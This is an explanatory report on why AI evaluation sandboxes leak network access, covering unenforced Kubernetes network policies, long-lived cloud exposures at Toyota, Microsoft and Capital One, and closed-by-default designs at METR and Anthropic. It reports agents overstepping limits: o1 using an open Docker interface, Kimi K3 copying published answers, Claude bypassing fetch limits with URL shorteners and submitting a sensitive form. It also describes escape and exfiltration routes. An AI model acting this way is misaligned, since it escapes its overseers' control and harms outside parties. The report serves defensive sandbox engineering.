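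Refusing to start would not have prevented the empty-list flaw, because the library had everything it needed to run and treated the empty list as no restriction. Claude Code could have made the error visible by displaying the limit actually in force at start-up. A user who had just written an empty allowlist would have noticed the words "network: unrestricted".

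## Container rules that are accepted but not enforced

A coding tool usually reads and applies network rules itself. Kubernetes, the container-management software, accepts and stores a rule, called a NetworkPolicy, but leaves enforcement to a separate network plugin. According to Kubernetes's *Network Policies*, a policy "will have no effect" if the plugin does not support NetworkPolicy.

Many agent sandboxes run on Kubernetes, including METR's. The Kubernetes community develops Agent Sandbox, a standard way to create these sandboxes (not the agent-sandbox tool for shared research computers). In Agent Sandbox's *Composing Sandbox with Network Policies*, the network policy is an optional addition.

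### From a stored rule to an open connection

Kubernetes runs containers in small groups called pods. The machines it manages form a cluster, and each machine is a node. By default a pod can connect to anything, so an owner who wants a sealed sandbox might write a policy that selects every pod and permits no outgoing traffic. On a cluster whose plugin ignores policies, this happens next:

1. The owner submits the policy to the API server, the program that receives instructions for the cluster.
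2. The API server checks the policy's format, stores it and reports success.
3. A plugin with policy support would now set up filters on each node. The installed plugin does nothing.
4. The owner lists the cluster's policies and sees the new one.
5. An agent in one of the pods connects to an outside website.

ADMIN Magazine's *Kubernetes networking in the kernel* names Flannel as a plugin with which Kubernetes accepts network policies but does not enforce them. Google Cloud's *Control communication between Pods and Services using network policies* explains that clusters on Google's managed Kubernetes service also do not enforce policies if they have no suitable plugin.

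The API server does not report an error because owners describe the state they want, and other components then try to bring the cluster into line with it. A policy that nothing will ever enforce therefore looks the same as one that a plugin is about to apply. The Kubernetes API cannot show when a plugin has handled a policy.

Kubernetes can reject a bad configuration when the fault is in the submitted file. In an example from Agent Sandbox, the cluster rejects any sandbox that lacks a particular isolation layer and returns an error that names the missing setting. But this kind of check covers only the file, so it cannot detect whether the network plugin works.

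### Why an audit passes and a connection test fails

An audit of the configuration establishes what the owner asked for, whereas a connection test establishes what the network allows:

| Check | What it examines | Result if nothing enforces the policy |
|---|---|---|
| List the cluster's policies | The stored rule | Passes |
| Scan the configuration file | The text of the rule | Passes |
| Look for a plugin that supports policies | The installed software | Fails |
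| Try a forbidden connection from the sandbox | The traffic | Fails |

*Kata-Isolated Per-Owner Agent Warm Pool on AKS*, Agent Sandbox's guide to running a separate agent for each user on Microsoft's cloud, warns that a cluster without a policy engine "will silently ignore" the guide's network policy. Yet the guide's step for confirming the policy only lists it, without testing that a forbidden connection fails. The guide checks routing much more carefully, by having each agent start its replies with its owner's name so that a request that reaches the wrong agent gets a visibly wrong answer.

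The guide's policy is also looser than its description. According to the guide, an agent cannot reach the Kubernetes API server or other services in the cluster. But the rule meant for the model provider permits port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, without naming a destination. It therefore covers every address, so the agent could apparently reach any website and possibly some of the cluster's own services. Listing the policy would not reveal this either, unless the reader noticed the missing destination.

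Another Agent Sandbox example does test the traffic. It creates two sandboxes and a policy that lets only one of them reach github.com, then tries to copy a code repository from GitHub inside each. The copy succeeds in the sandbox with access and fails in the other. The test needs the successful copy because a failure alone might only mean that the network was down.

An owner can sometimes notice an unenforced policy by accident. A policy that blocks all outgoing traffic also blocks name lookups, so programs in the pod should soon start to fail. If an owner applies such a policy and everything still works, the plugin is probably not enforcing it.

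Logs may not help, because the standard policy format has no option to log which connections a policy blocked or accepted. Some plugins provide their own logging.

### Late, partial and suspended enforcement

Even a plugin that supports policies may not enforce them all the time. AWS explains that in "standard mode", the default on Amazon's Kubernetes service, a new pod starts with all traffic allowed while the plugin sets up its policies. A stricter mode starts pods with all traffic blocked. The default seems to fall short of the Kubernetes documentation, which requires filtering to work from the moment a container starts, once the plugin has processed the policy.

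A connection test run a minute after the pod starts would miss this gap. The gap may not matter for an agent that receives its first task later, but a program that starts with the container could use it.

According to AWS, strict mode also had a fault before version 1.19.3 of the plugin. Deleting a pod's policies left it open to all traffic instead of returning it to its original closed state. A test at start-up would have passed, because the pod opened only later, when somebody deleted the policies. In another case AWS describes, the policies existed but the plugin never created the intermediate records that carry them to the nodes, so the program that blocks traffic had no rules to apply.

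On some Google clusters, enforcement begins only after Google's software rebuilds the nodes, which may not happen until the next maintenance window. The network may therefore stay open for some time after its owner turns enforcement on. Google's documentation includes a command for checking whether enforcement is active.

Some pods use their node's network directly instead of having their own. Most plugins ignore policies for these pods, and neither of Google's managed plugins enforces them. So a cluster can pass a connection test from one pod while another pod covered by the same policy is still unrestricted.

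GitLab 14.10, from 2022, installed the Cilium plugin in audit mode by default, so policies logged violations without blocking traffic. GitLab explained this in its troubleshooting advice under "Traffic is not being blocked as expected". Audit mode is a sensible way to test a policy before enforcing it, and it leaves a record of violations, but the owner has to know the mode is on and remember to turn it off.

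The same policy can also have different effects under different plugins. A rule that permits every IP address includes other pods in the cluster under one of Google's plugins but not under the other. An owner who moves a tested policy from the second plugin to the first could therefore open connections with those pods without changing the policy.

The policy format has its own version of the empty-allowlist problem. If an owner omits the field that specifies the direction of traffic and lists no outgoing rules, Kubernetes applies the policy only to incoming connections and leaves outgoing traffic open.

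Cloud providers sensibly advise deleting unenforced policies, though not always for security reasons. Google recommends it because the policies might block traffic unexpectedly if somebody later installs a plugin that enforces them. AWS's *Disable Kubernetes network policies for Amazon EKS Pod network traffic* tells users to delete every policy before turning enforcement off. Deletion also keeps auditors from finding rules that do nothing, a benefit neither page mentions.

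Kubernetes developers have tried to test plugins more systematically. Kubernetes (2021) describes a tool that applies policies to a standard set of pods and checks whether the resulting connections match the intended ones. Its example bug was in a plugin that blocked too many connections and kept blocking them after the policies were removed. The tool can also detect plugins that block too little, but only on the cluster where somebody runs it.

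### What studies of real configurations found

For *Inside Job* (2025), Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues installed 287 open-source applications one at a time in a test cluster. They compared each application's configuration with the ports it opened and found 634 network misconfigurations. The most common was having no network policy enabled, which affected 241 applications (84%).

The applications came from six organisations, and the share without an enabled policy varied widely between them. Bitnami, Banzai Cloud and the Prometheus community publish configurations for other people to use, and 232 of their 234 applications had no enabled policy. Only two of the 46 applications that Wikimedia and the European Environment Agency maintain for their own software lacked one.

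Developers who publish configurations told the researchers that users should write their own policies because every installation is different. One recommended that security-conscious users start with "allow nothing" and add what they need. The advice is reasonable, but a user who installs a ready-made application may assume that its developers have already secured it. Irregular and its customers may have had a similar misunderstanding about who controlled network access.

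A missing policy is easier to find than an unenforced one, because an owner can list the policies. Bufalino and colleagues also enabled the policies in all 101 applications that came with them. In 18 of these applications, other pods in the cluster could still reach misconfigured ports. At the European Environment Agency, eight of the 19 applications had a network misconfiguration to begin with, and eight still had reachable ports with policies enabled.

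Some of these port numbers changed each time the application started, which makes it hard to write a narrow rule for them. Other applications had strict policies that had no effect because their pods used the node's network. The study covers connections inside a cluster, not egress to the internet. Those connections matter for agent sandboxes when, for example, a neighbouring container holds the answers to a test.

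The number of misconfigurations is a poor measure of danger. Bufalino and colleagues needed help from each application's developers to judge severity, and the developers accepted the findings but sometimes classed this type of problem as minor. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) likewise found that most misconfigurations had limited impact and very few posed serious risks.

Automated scanners would have missed much of this. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested ten scanners on 241 configuration files with deliberate faults. The files covered five recommendations about network policies, and no scanner detected violations of more than two. Six detected none, including KICS and Trivy, the two with the best overall coverage. Five recommendations is a small sample, but a more basic limitation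 is that scanners like these read files before anyone installs the application, and the files don't show which network plugin the cluster will have.

Scanners that connect to a running cluster could detect more, but Bufalino and colleagues found that they mostly read the stored configuration from the API server. Like someone who lists the policies, they then can't tell whether the rules are enforced. Some security platforms record real traffic and can generate policies from it, assuming that all of it was legitimate. If an agent made a connection during the recording that should have been blocked, the new policy could explicitly allow it.

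Hardening guides cover the subject only briefly. The most widely used one, from the Center for Internet Security, has 131 recommendations, and two of them concern network policies. The first is to check that the plugin supports these policies, which would catch the simplest form of the fault. The second is to give every namespace (a named section of a cluster) a policy, but a policy that permits everything would satisfy it.

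### Over-generous settings and software flaws

Container settings unrelated to network policies can also be too permissive. Some give the container access to its host machine, which lets an agent escape without exploiting a software flaw.

It is hard to establish how often real escapes depend on an overly permissive setting rather than a software flaw. Seven of the eight escape tasks in Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* rely on such a setting, but the designers chose that mix, so it doesn't show how common either cause is in real incidents.

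Surveys offer only indirect evidence. In a 2024 Red Hat survey cited by Bufalino and colleagues, 89% of 600 IT professionals had experienced at least one security incident, and 40% had had problems related to misconfiguration. Red Hat sells security software for Kubernetes, and the figures do not separate escapes from other incidents. Still, the survey suggests that misconfiguration is a common cause of problems.

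*Security Misconfigurations in Open Source Kubernetes Manifests*, by Rahman, Shamim and colleagues, gives a better idea of how common the risky settings are. The researchers examined 1,796 configuration files by hand to identify the kinds of mistake in them and found 794 misconfigurations, more than half of which were unencrypted web connections. Only 50, or about 6%, were settings that weaken the barrier between a container and its host, such as sharing the host's network, granting extra system privileges or exposing Docker's control interface.

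These settings were rare and easy to overlook. Two of the researchers, both experienced with Kubernetes, first reviewed the files separately. One identified 11 categories of misconfiguration and the other only six. The second reviewer had not known about the five missing categories, which were all settings that weaken the barrier and accounted for 40 of the 50 cases. That reviewer was reading the files to find security mistakes, and an operator whose containers work has much less reason to question these settings.

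None of the 11 categories is a missing or unenforced network policy. The researchers' automated tool, built around those categories, also failed to report missing policies when Bufalino and colleagues tested it.

### The open management interface in OpenAI's o1 tests

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report for its o1 models, describes an early public case of an agent finding such an opening. In one capture-the-flag task, the model had to break into software running in another container, but a bug in the test infrastructure prevented that container from starting. The model searched the network for its target and found Docker's management interface on the test host, which a misconfiguration had left accessible. It tried to find out why the target would not start, then used the interface to launch a new copy of it in a way that revealed the flag.

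The test environment had two faults, a broken container and an open interface, and the model's success could have hidden both. If the interface had been closed, the model would have failed the task, and an engineer would probably have found the broken container. The open interface could also have gone unnoticed if the container had worked, because the model would have had little reason to look for another route. In this case, though, the model's score was a clue that something was wrong, because nobody could have solved the task as designed.

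OpenAI considered the behaviour benign and typical of troubleshooting, but also an example of a model gaining more access when its goal proved impossible and using that access in an unexpected way. Two years later, several of Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents also began with a task the agent could not complete as intended.

The o1 test host used Docker, but a Kubernetes network policy might not have closed this route even if a plugin had enforced it. The standard policies always allow traffic between a pod and the node it runs on, so a pod can still reach its node even when a rule blocks all outgoing connections. So the owner has to secure the management interface itself.

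## Cloud data left open for years: Toyota, Microsoft and Capital One

OpenAI's model found the open Docker interface from inside the test network, whereas anyone on the internet may be able to find an opening in misconfigured cloud storage. These openings can last for months or years even though many people could report them. Toyota left customers' data open for more than nine years, and Microsoft exposed private files for up to three. Capital One learned of its fault from a stranger's email, about four months after an intruder first tried to reach its data.

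| | Toyota | Microsoft | Capital One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended access | Toyota and its contractor | Anyone could download certain AI models | The bank's own systems |
| Actual access | Outsiders could reach the data | Anyone with the link could read, change or delete everything in the storage account | An outsider could send commands through the firewall and copy customer data |
| Known duration | 9 years 5 months | Up to 2 years 11 months | At least 4 months |
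| Discoverer | Not named | Wiz, a security company | A stranger who saw a file on GitHub |
| Scale | 2.15 million customers | 38 terabytes | About 106 million people |

### Toyota: a server set to public

Toyota's exposed data came from services that connect cars to the internet for navigation and emergency help. According to SC Magazine, chassis numbers, navigation terminal IDs, and timestamped vehicle locations were exposed from November 6, 2013 to April 17, 2023. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that the exposure affected almost everyone in Japan who had signed up for Toyota's main cloud services since 2012. Somebody had set a cloud system to public instead of private. When asked why it took so long to notice, a Toyota spokesperson said there had been "a lack of active detection mechanisms".

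According to Toyota's July 2023 report on the causes, one staff member could make a server public without anyone else's approval, and the contractor, Toyota Connected, had no adequate way to check the setting. The people who later ran the server and their colleagues did not notice for years that it was public. Toyota had given the contractor rules on protecting personal data but had not done enough to check whether the contractor's staff followed them.

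The report also mentions that staff mistakenly stored personal data on servers that were already public. A check run when somebody makes a server public could miss this, because the server may hold nothing sensitive yet. An allowlist has the same weakness, since an entry for a code-hosting site may be harmless until somebody uploads the answers to a test there.

Once Toyota looked, it found more. It reviewed every cloud environment that Toyota Connected managed, and on May 31, 2023 Toyota disclosed two further exposures:

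- Data used to update maps in about 260,000 customers' cars had been accessible since February 2015.
- Files from overseas dealers, some with customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, had been accessible since October 2016.

So a review that took a matter of weeks turned up faults that were more than six and eight years old. (The figure of 260,000 covers the whole period. The system normally deleted the map data soon after sending the update, so much less of it was open at any one time.)

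Toyota now blocks staff from making a server public unless it meets set conditions, and a monitoring tool checks the settings continuously. It is also retraining staff who only work near the data, so that someone might notice a fault if the tool fails.

### Microsoft: a link that opened the whole account

Unlike Toyota's mistake, Microsoft's was not visible in the server's settings. Its AI researchers had posted a link on GitHub for downloading image-recognition models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that the link contained a shared access signature, a signed token that grants access to anyone who has the link. The person who creates the token chooses how much it covers, what the holder may do and when it expires.

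This token gave access to the entire storage account, not just the models. The account also held backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Because the token allowed full control, a stranger could also have deleted the files or replaced the models with malicious versions for other researchers to download.

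Wiz sells tools for finding such faults, so it has an interest in making them sound serious, but Microsoft confirmed the exposure. Microsoft told The Record that no customer data was exposed and no other internal services were at risk.

The storage account would still have looked private to an administrator who inspected it. The user's browser creates this kind of token, and Azure keeps no record that it exists. Logs can show that somebody is using a token, but the owner has to turn on logging for each account and pay for it. Even then, the logs don't show unused tokens.

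According to Wiz's timeline, Microsoft's researchers first published a token in July 2020, with an expiry date of October 5, 2021. On October 6, 2021, somebody changed the expiry date to October 6, 2051. The token's signature covers its expiry date, so this meant generating a new token, and whoever did so could have chosen a narrower scope. When a link expires, it stops working and people who want the models complain. Whether or not anyone complained in this case, somebody extended the expiry date within a day, while the excessive scope remained until Wiz reported it on June 22, 2023. Microsoft cancelled the token two days later.

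The timeline does not give the scope of the 2020 token. If that scope was narrower than the replacement token's, the exposure lasted about 20 months instead of nearly three years.

Wiz recommends keeping files meant for sharing in a separate storage account. This seems the most robust of its suggestions, because an overly broad token would then expose only those files. Wiz also recommends a different type of token that expires within seven days. That would limit the damage from a forgotten link, but it doesn't suit public downloads well, since somebody would have to replace the link every week and might well look for a way around the limit.

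### Capital One: evidence in the logs

Capital One, a US bank, kept credit card applications in rented cloud storage that was not open to the public. But a misconfigured firewall let an outsider's commands reach one of the bank's servers, and through it the stored data. An FBI agent, Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, reconstructs what happened, largely from the bank's own logs:

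| Date (2019) | Event |
|---|---|
| March 12 | Somebody using a privacy service tries to reach the bank's data |
| March 22 | The intruder lists the bank's storage folders and copies application data |
| April 21 | The intruder lists the folders again; a file on GitHub with the same timestamp names more than 700 of them |
| July 17 | A stranger emails the bank to say that some of its data seems to be on GitHub |

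Capital One confirmed the intrusion on July 19 and says it affected about 100 million people in the US and 6 million in Canada. The count of exposed Social Security numbers rose from about 120,000 in Martini's complaint to about 144,700, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*. The bank found roughly 4,700 of those as late as January 2021.

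The logs contained at least two good clues. Martini believes that some of the commands on March 22 came through Tor, the anonymising network that gave away an agent at AISI in 2026. The intruder also listed storage folders using an account that was not normally used for that. Yet this evidence led to nothing for almost four months.

It is not clear whether an alarm went off at the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the US, found that the bank had failed to deal effectively with alerts in its cloud systems. But the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) does not connect this failure to the intrusion, and the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

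According to the order, Capital One's internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses in the cloud systems but did raise some concerns, and the board failed to make managers act on certain ones. It is unclear from the order whether the firewall was among them. OCC (2020) announced an $80 million penalty, citing the bank's failure to assess the risks before moving to the cloud and to correct the deficiencies in time.

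The intruder is known to have had access, or sought it, for four months, but the firewall may have been misconfigured for much longer. The OCC traces Capital One's poor risk assessment to around 2015, when the bank was preparing its move to the cloud, but that date does not establish when the firewall error began.

Capital One says on its website that an outside security researcher reported "the configuration vulnerability", which slightly overstates what was reported. The email that Martini reproduces mentions leaked data and a GitHub address, but no firewall. The researcher had found material the intruder left in public, and the bank used that to find the fault.

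### Open to a search from outside

At all three organisations, the systems worked for their users. Drivers got their maps, researchers downloaded their models, and the bank processed its applications. None of them had any reason to try access that should have been blocked, so ordinary use didn't reveal the problem, as Saltzer and Schroeder had warned.

Outsiders can search for open storage, which is a big difference from a sandbox. Wiz found Microsoft's link while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage. Paige Thompson, the Capital One intruder, built a tool that scanned Amazon's cloud for misconfigured accounts, then took data from more than 30 organisations, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*.

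So an outside search may lead to a report or a theft, depending on who runs it, or it may lead to nothing. Toyota's data was open for more than nine years, and either nobody found it or nobody who did told the company. As of May 2023, Toyota knew of no malicious use, but that doesn't show that nobody copied the data. Capital One could work out what had been taken because it had detailed logs and knew what to look for once the email arrived.

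A scan of the internet would not normally reveal a gap in a sandbox's egress filter, because the forbidden connection starts inside the sandbox. To expose the gap, someone has to test the filter from inside, or an agent has to use the gap. An agent that finds it has no particular reason to report it, and outsiders see only the traffic that comes out.

Which checks are useful also depends on the type of fault. A tool that reads settings, like Toyota's, should find a public server within minutes or hours. It would have found nothing wrong with Microsoft's storage account, just as a list of Kubernetes policies looks correct when nothing enforces them. To find Microsoft's fault, somebody had to use the published link and see what else it gave access to. The equivalent test for a sandbox is to try a permitted route and check everything it can reach, as well as trying a forbidden one.

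### Why loose settings accumulate

The 2017 study of system administrators found that people who fix strict settings by trial and error can grant too much access, which is one reason loose settings build up. Microsoft's 30-year extension fits this pattern, although nobody has explained why the person chose that date.

Firewall rules show a related problem. Avishai Wool's *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004) examined 37 companies' rule sets for 12 kinds of serious error. It found that firewalls were often badly configured and that more complex rule sets had more errors. His follow-up, *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010), found the same link with complexity in a larger sample that included products from two manufacturers. The earlier study had suggested that newer software versions had fewer errors, but the later one found no significant sign of this.

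Both studies are old, and a correlation does not prove that complexity causes the errors. Large organisations have complicated rules, but they may also differ from small ones in other ways that lead to errors. The explanation is still plausible, because each new exception makes the rules harder to read. Administrators also have a reason to leave old exceptions in place, since deleting one risks a complaint from somebody who still needs it.

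A difference in lifespan would be enough to fill a system with loose settings, even if people rarely made them. In a steady state, the number of faults present at any time is

faults present = new faults per month × average lifespan in months

Suppose a company's engineers make ten settings too strict each month and one too loose. The strict ones last a day before somebody complains, and the loose ones last three years. On a typical day, the company has about 0.3 settings that are too strict (10 per month × 1/30 of a month) and 36 that are too loose (1 per month × 36 months). The numbers are invented, but changing them would not affect the result much because several years is so much longer than a day. An engineer who fixed ten overly strict settings a month would mostly remember those, and could easily conclude that the company errs on the side of caution.

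### Exposures that nobody has found

It is much harder to say how common such faults are. *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed* (2025), by El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich, tries to measure part of the problem. The researchers searched a large collection of publicly accessible cloud storage for passwords and other secrets, found 215 cases of exposed credentials and reported them to the owners and cloud providers. Their reports led to fixes in 95 cases, or about 44%, so discovery does not always end an exposure. The study does not establish how long each exposure had lasted before it was found, and it covers only storage that the researchers could find and open.

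That last limitation applies to every figure here. The records include only exposures that someone discovered, and nobody knows how many others there are. This selection effect distorts the durations in more than one direction.

A scan on a single day tends to catch long-lasting exposures. Suppose half of all exposures last one month and half last 36 months, so the average is 18.5 months. On any given day, 36 long exposures are open for each short one, so the exposures a scan finds last about 35 months on average, nearly twice the average for all exposures.

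Incident reports can err the other way. An exposure's full duration is known only once somebody finds and closes it, so the reported durations leave out exposures that are still open, which may include the oldest. If Toyota had published its figures at the end of April 2023, they would have included the exposure that ended that month but not the map data or the dealers' files, which were still accessible. Publicity also distorts the record, because a leak that affects millions of people is more likely to reach a regulator or a newspaper than a small one.

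Large companies with security staff missed these faults for nine years, three years and four months, but those durations are not estimates of how long a typical fault lasts. Records of gaps in agent sandboxes are probably even less complete, because outsiders cannot scan for the gaps and transcript searches find only those that an agent used.

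## Outbound access closed by default: METR's platform and Anthropic's internet cut-off

Outsiders cannot scan for gaps in a sandbox's egress filter, so its operators have to prevent or find them themselves. Starting with no outbound access prevents many gaps, because a forgotten setting then leaves the network closed. METR's Hawk platform works this way. Anthropic and AISI moved towards this default after the incidents of summer 2026, and OpenAI's Codex also runs commands without network access by default.

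### How a task gets internet access on Hawk

People launch tasks on Hawk in batches called eval sets. Each task has a sandbox definition, a file that describes its containers and their network. The task's author can request internet access there, either by listing particular domains or by adding a single line, `network_mode: bridge`, that opens access to every domain.

The eval set's isolation level determines whether the request takes effect. At the standard level, the task's definition decides. At the strict level, the person who launches the eval set decides, by listing the permitted hosts. According to METR, the possible outcomes are:

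| | Standard | Strict, no hosts listed | Strict, two hosts listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task requests no access | No internet | No internet | The two hosts |
| Task requests the whole internet | The whole internet | Hawk refuses the task | The two hosts |

An operator can make the strict setting the default for a whole installation. Individual tasks then can't opt out, but the person launching the eval set still can.

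### How refusal exposes a mistake

Suppose somebody reuses a colleague's task for an offline test, and its definition still contains the `bridge` line. At the standard level, the agent starts with full internet access and nothing fails. At the strict level, Hawk rejects the task when it loads, so the forgotten line causes an error that somebody has to deal with before any agent runs.

This works because the task's author and the person launching it each write down what they want, and Hawk compares the two. In Irregular's environment, the prompt didn't match the network, and apparently nobody compared them. Hawk doesn't check prompts either, but a strict eval set with no hosts listed would have made the prompt's description of the network accurate.

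Hawk also rejects some definitions that contradict themselves. It grants internet access to a whole sandbox, not to one container, so opening the network for the agent could also open it for another container that the author wanted offline. If the author has put that other container on an internal network, Hawk rejects the definition "rather than quietly putting the service online". For a container that holds reference solutions or hidden tests, METR recommends a stronger setting, `network_mode: none`, which keeps it offline whatever the other containers can reach.

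If someone forgets to give a pod a network policy, its outbound access stays open on an ordinary Kubernetes cluster but is blocked on Hawk. Hawk's cluster-wide rule covers every sandbox pod, so a pod without its own permission has no outbound access, even for name lookups. Its programs soon stop working, and somebody should notice the mistake.

Hawk accepts a list of permitted hosts that is longer than the task needs. If the person launching an eval set permits two hosts for a task that needs none, the task runs normally with both hosts open.

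A refusal can also lead to a careless fix. The person who gets the error can list the hosts the task needs, return to the standard level, or enter `*`, which opens the whole internet. Entering `*` takes the least work, and the research on access-denied problems suggests that some people will choose it. But the `*` then appears in the eval set's configuration, where a reviewer can find it more easily than in the definition of one task among many.

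At the strict level, Hawk refuses partial wildcards such as `*.example.com`. This rules out entries like the one in Docker's preset that covers file storage for every Azure customer. The drawback is that the user has to find and name each host. In METR's example, downloading from Hugging Face also requires access to `us.aws.cdn.hf.co` and `cas-server.xethub.hf.co`. Users who tire of finding these names may be tempted to use a wildcard instead.

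A sandbox that blocks outbound access by default still needs to be checked. METR says that Hawk does not yet test a sandbox for escape routes or validate its configuration automatically before a cybersecurity evaluation, and tells users to inspect the generated settings before a sensitive run. Those settings can be misread. When Hawk filters traffic through its proxy, the usual field for permitted domains is empty and the hosts are listed elsewhere, so someone who checks only that field could wrongly conclude that the sandbox is offline.

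The closed default also applies only to Hawk's Kubernetes sandboxes. If a developer runs the same task locally with Docker, Docker's network rules apply, so a task that was offline on the cluster may be online on a laptop.

### What an agent can do with a permitted host

On some installations, strict sandboxes reach their permitted hosts through a proxy that accepts only requests that normally retrieve data. The proxy makes an exception so that agents can copy code from GitHub and two similar sites, but not upload any. AISI's agents could have downloaded tools from GitHub under this rule, but they probably could not have created accounts there or proposed the malicious change. METR warns that an agent can still send information out by putting it in the address of a request.

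Copying the answers required only read access, so a ban on uploads would not have stopped Kimi K3. Hawk also has rules that restrict requests by path, so an evaluator can let an agent copy one organisation's repositories and block the rest of GitHub.

How tightly a plain host list restricts access depends on whether the installation uses the proxy. Without the proxy, Hawk allows every kind of request to each listed host, including uploads, and gives no error. An eval set with path rules fails to launch without the proxy, so the user finds out that the rules can't be enforced. Hawk could also block eval sets with plain lists from launching without the proxy, but that would stop many evaluations that work today.

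On Hawk, programs that ignore the proxy's settings cannot reach any of the listed hosts, whereas on Blaxel their traffic can go unfiltered. Hawk breaks more software (METR's examples include Java clients), but the user can see what has broken.

The proxy logs every request it passes on and, up to a limit, the requests it refuses. Hawk's ordinary command for viewing logs leaves these records out, so an operator has to get them from an archive. An evaluator who never retrieves them will not see that an agent has been visiting a host it didn't need.

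### Three packages, supplied in three ways

Suppose a task needs three Python packages. Two are on PyPI, and the third is only on GitHub. The evaluator could allow all internet access, write an allowlist, or install the packages in the sandbox before the run and keep the network closed.

| | Open internet | Domain allowlist | Local copies, network closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still reachable | Everything | The two PyPI hosts and all of GitHub | Nothing outside the sandbox |
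| What breaks | Nothing | Downloads from any other host | All downloads, including a fourth package the agent wants |
| If a mistake blocks too much | Unlikely to happen | An installation fails, and somebody notices | The task lacks a package, and somebody notices |
| If a mistake allows too much | No limit to get wrong | An extra host goes unnoticed | An open network goes unnoticed |

Local copies expose the least, and they suit this task because the evaluator knows in advance what the task needs. They also give every model the same software versions. But someone has to include any other packages the three depend on, and rebuild the sandbox when the task changes.

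But local copies of the packages make an open network harder to notice, because the task no longer uses the network and runs identically whether access is open or closed. The platform's default therefore matters most for this option. An evaluator who forgets the network setting gets a closed sandbox on Hawk and an open one on E2B, and the packages work in both.

Monitoring is much easier with local copies. The task has no reason to contact anything outside, so an alert for every outbound attempt would produce few false alarms. With an open network, somebody has to judge whether each connection was part of the task.

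The allowlist is the better choice if the agent must choose its own packages. The evaluator can narrow it by installing the GitHub package in advance and permitting only the two PyPI hosts, or by using a path rule to limit GitHub access to that package's repository. Either would block access to benchmark answers elsewhere on GitHub, but not to any on PyPI.

An evaluator with many tasks might prefer to keep the copies on a shared internal server. OpenAI's package server did a similar job, but agents used it to get online and to exchange messages. A server that holds a fixed set of packages, has no internet connection and accepts no uploads would give agents far fewer ways to do either.

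### Anthropic's changes in August and October 2026

In its August 31 post, Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. After the July incidents, it paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own evaluations.

Both have resumed under new rules. By default, a cybersecurity evaluation must run in a hardened sandbox with no outside connection except to the model, and somebody must verify this configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, and says it follows them internally. If an evaluator needs internet access for an unreleased model, Anthropic works with them to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

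Anthropic also now recommends that prompts give an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of a claim, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the network open, the claim becomes false, as it did in Irregular's environment, but the instruction still applies and a monitor can check whether the agent obeyed it.

Anthropic had started a wider security effort in April, which included setting its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Anthropic says this effort missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Blocking traffic from its own clusters could not have blocked traffic from Irregular's machines, so the new rules for outside testers matter. Those rules still depend on each tester's checks, and Anthropic's post does not describe how it will confirm that testers do them.

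In October, Anthropic went further and cut live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that the cut-off will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents.

The decision accompanied Anthropic's October 9 report on the milder cases of misbehaviour. Claude had submitted a sensitive form, exploited a basic software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used URL shorteners, which replace one web address with another, to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

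The August default addressed networks that should have been closed. The October cut-off also removes access that Anthropic had presumably granted on purpose, which a configuration check would not have flagged. The cut-off is blunt, but it works without anyone having to predict every way an agent might misuse a website. The URL shorteners are an example of why such prediction is difficult, since a filter that checks only the address an agent submits can miss where that address leads.

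Anthropic observed these behaviours in internal use as well as in evaluations, but the reported cut-off covers only evaluations. The cut-off also makes it harder to test how a model behaves on the live web, where customers will use it, so a model could pass every offline test and still submit a form it shouldn't after release.

### AISI's rule on justification

Open internet access was standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests until the July incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI says granting access must now "be actively justified rather than a default". It is also building finer network controls into its simulated networks.

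Under the old practice, somebody had to realise that a judgment made for weaker models was out of date, and AISI realised this too late. Requiring a reason for every grant of access should make people reconsider that judgment with each new evaluation. But writing the reason could become routine, as approving prompts did for many Claude Code users. Listing the hosts an agent needs would be more useful than writing only that the test needs the internet, because a reviewer can compare the list with the filter.

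### Whether realistic tests need the internet

AISI and Irregular both defend internet access because it makes tests more realistic, and Irregular calls controlled access "at times critical". AISI also wanted its agents to be able to download tools. If a model is tested without something that attackers have, its developer might underestimate it and release it without adequate safeguards.

That concern is serious, but it doesn't justify the accidental connection in Irregular's own environment. That test was also unrealistic in this respect, because the agent was wrongly told it had no internet access, which wouldn't happen to a real attacker.

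The need for tools is a weaker argument for open access. An evaluator can install common hacking tools in advance, as with the three Python packages. An attacker might want something the evaluator did not foresee, but read-only access to a few sites would cover many of those cases. AISI's plan for finer controls suggests it now thinks it can keep much of the realism without allowing full access.

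Internet access can also make a test less accurate if it lets an agent copy a published solution, as Kimi K3 did. An evaluator measuring hacking skill may therefore get a more accurate result on a closed network.

Some abilities, such as researching a real company or persuading a stranger to run a file, are harder to measure offline. A simulation can test them in part, but its websites and people may be unconvincing. Testing on the real internet affects people who never agreed to take part, as happened when AISI's agent sent messages and files to strangers. Anthropic's exception for evaluators who can reliably stop a run seems a reasonable compromise, provided they can stop it before the first message goes out, not just after an alert.

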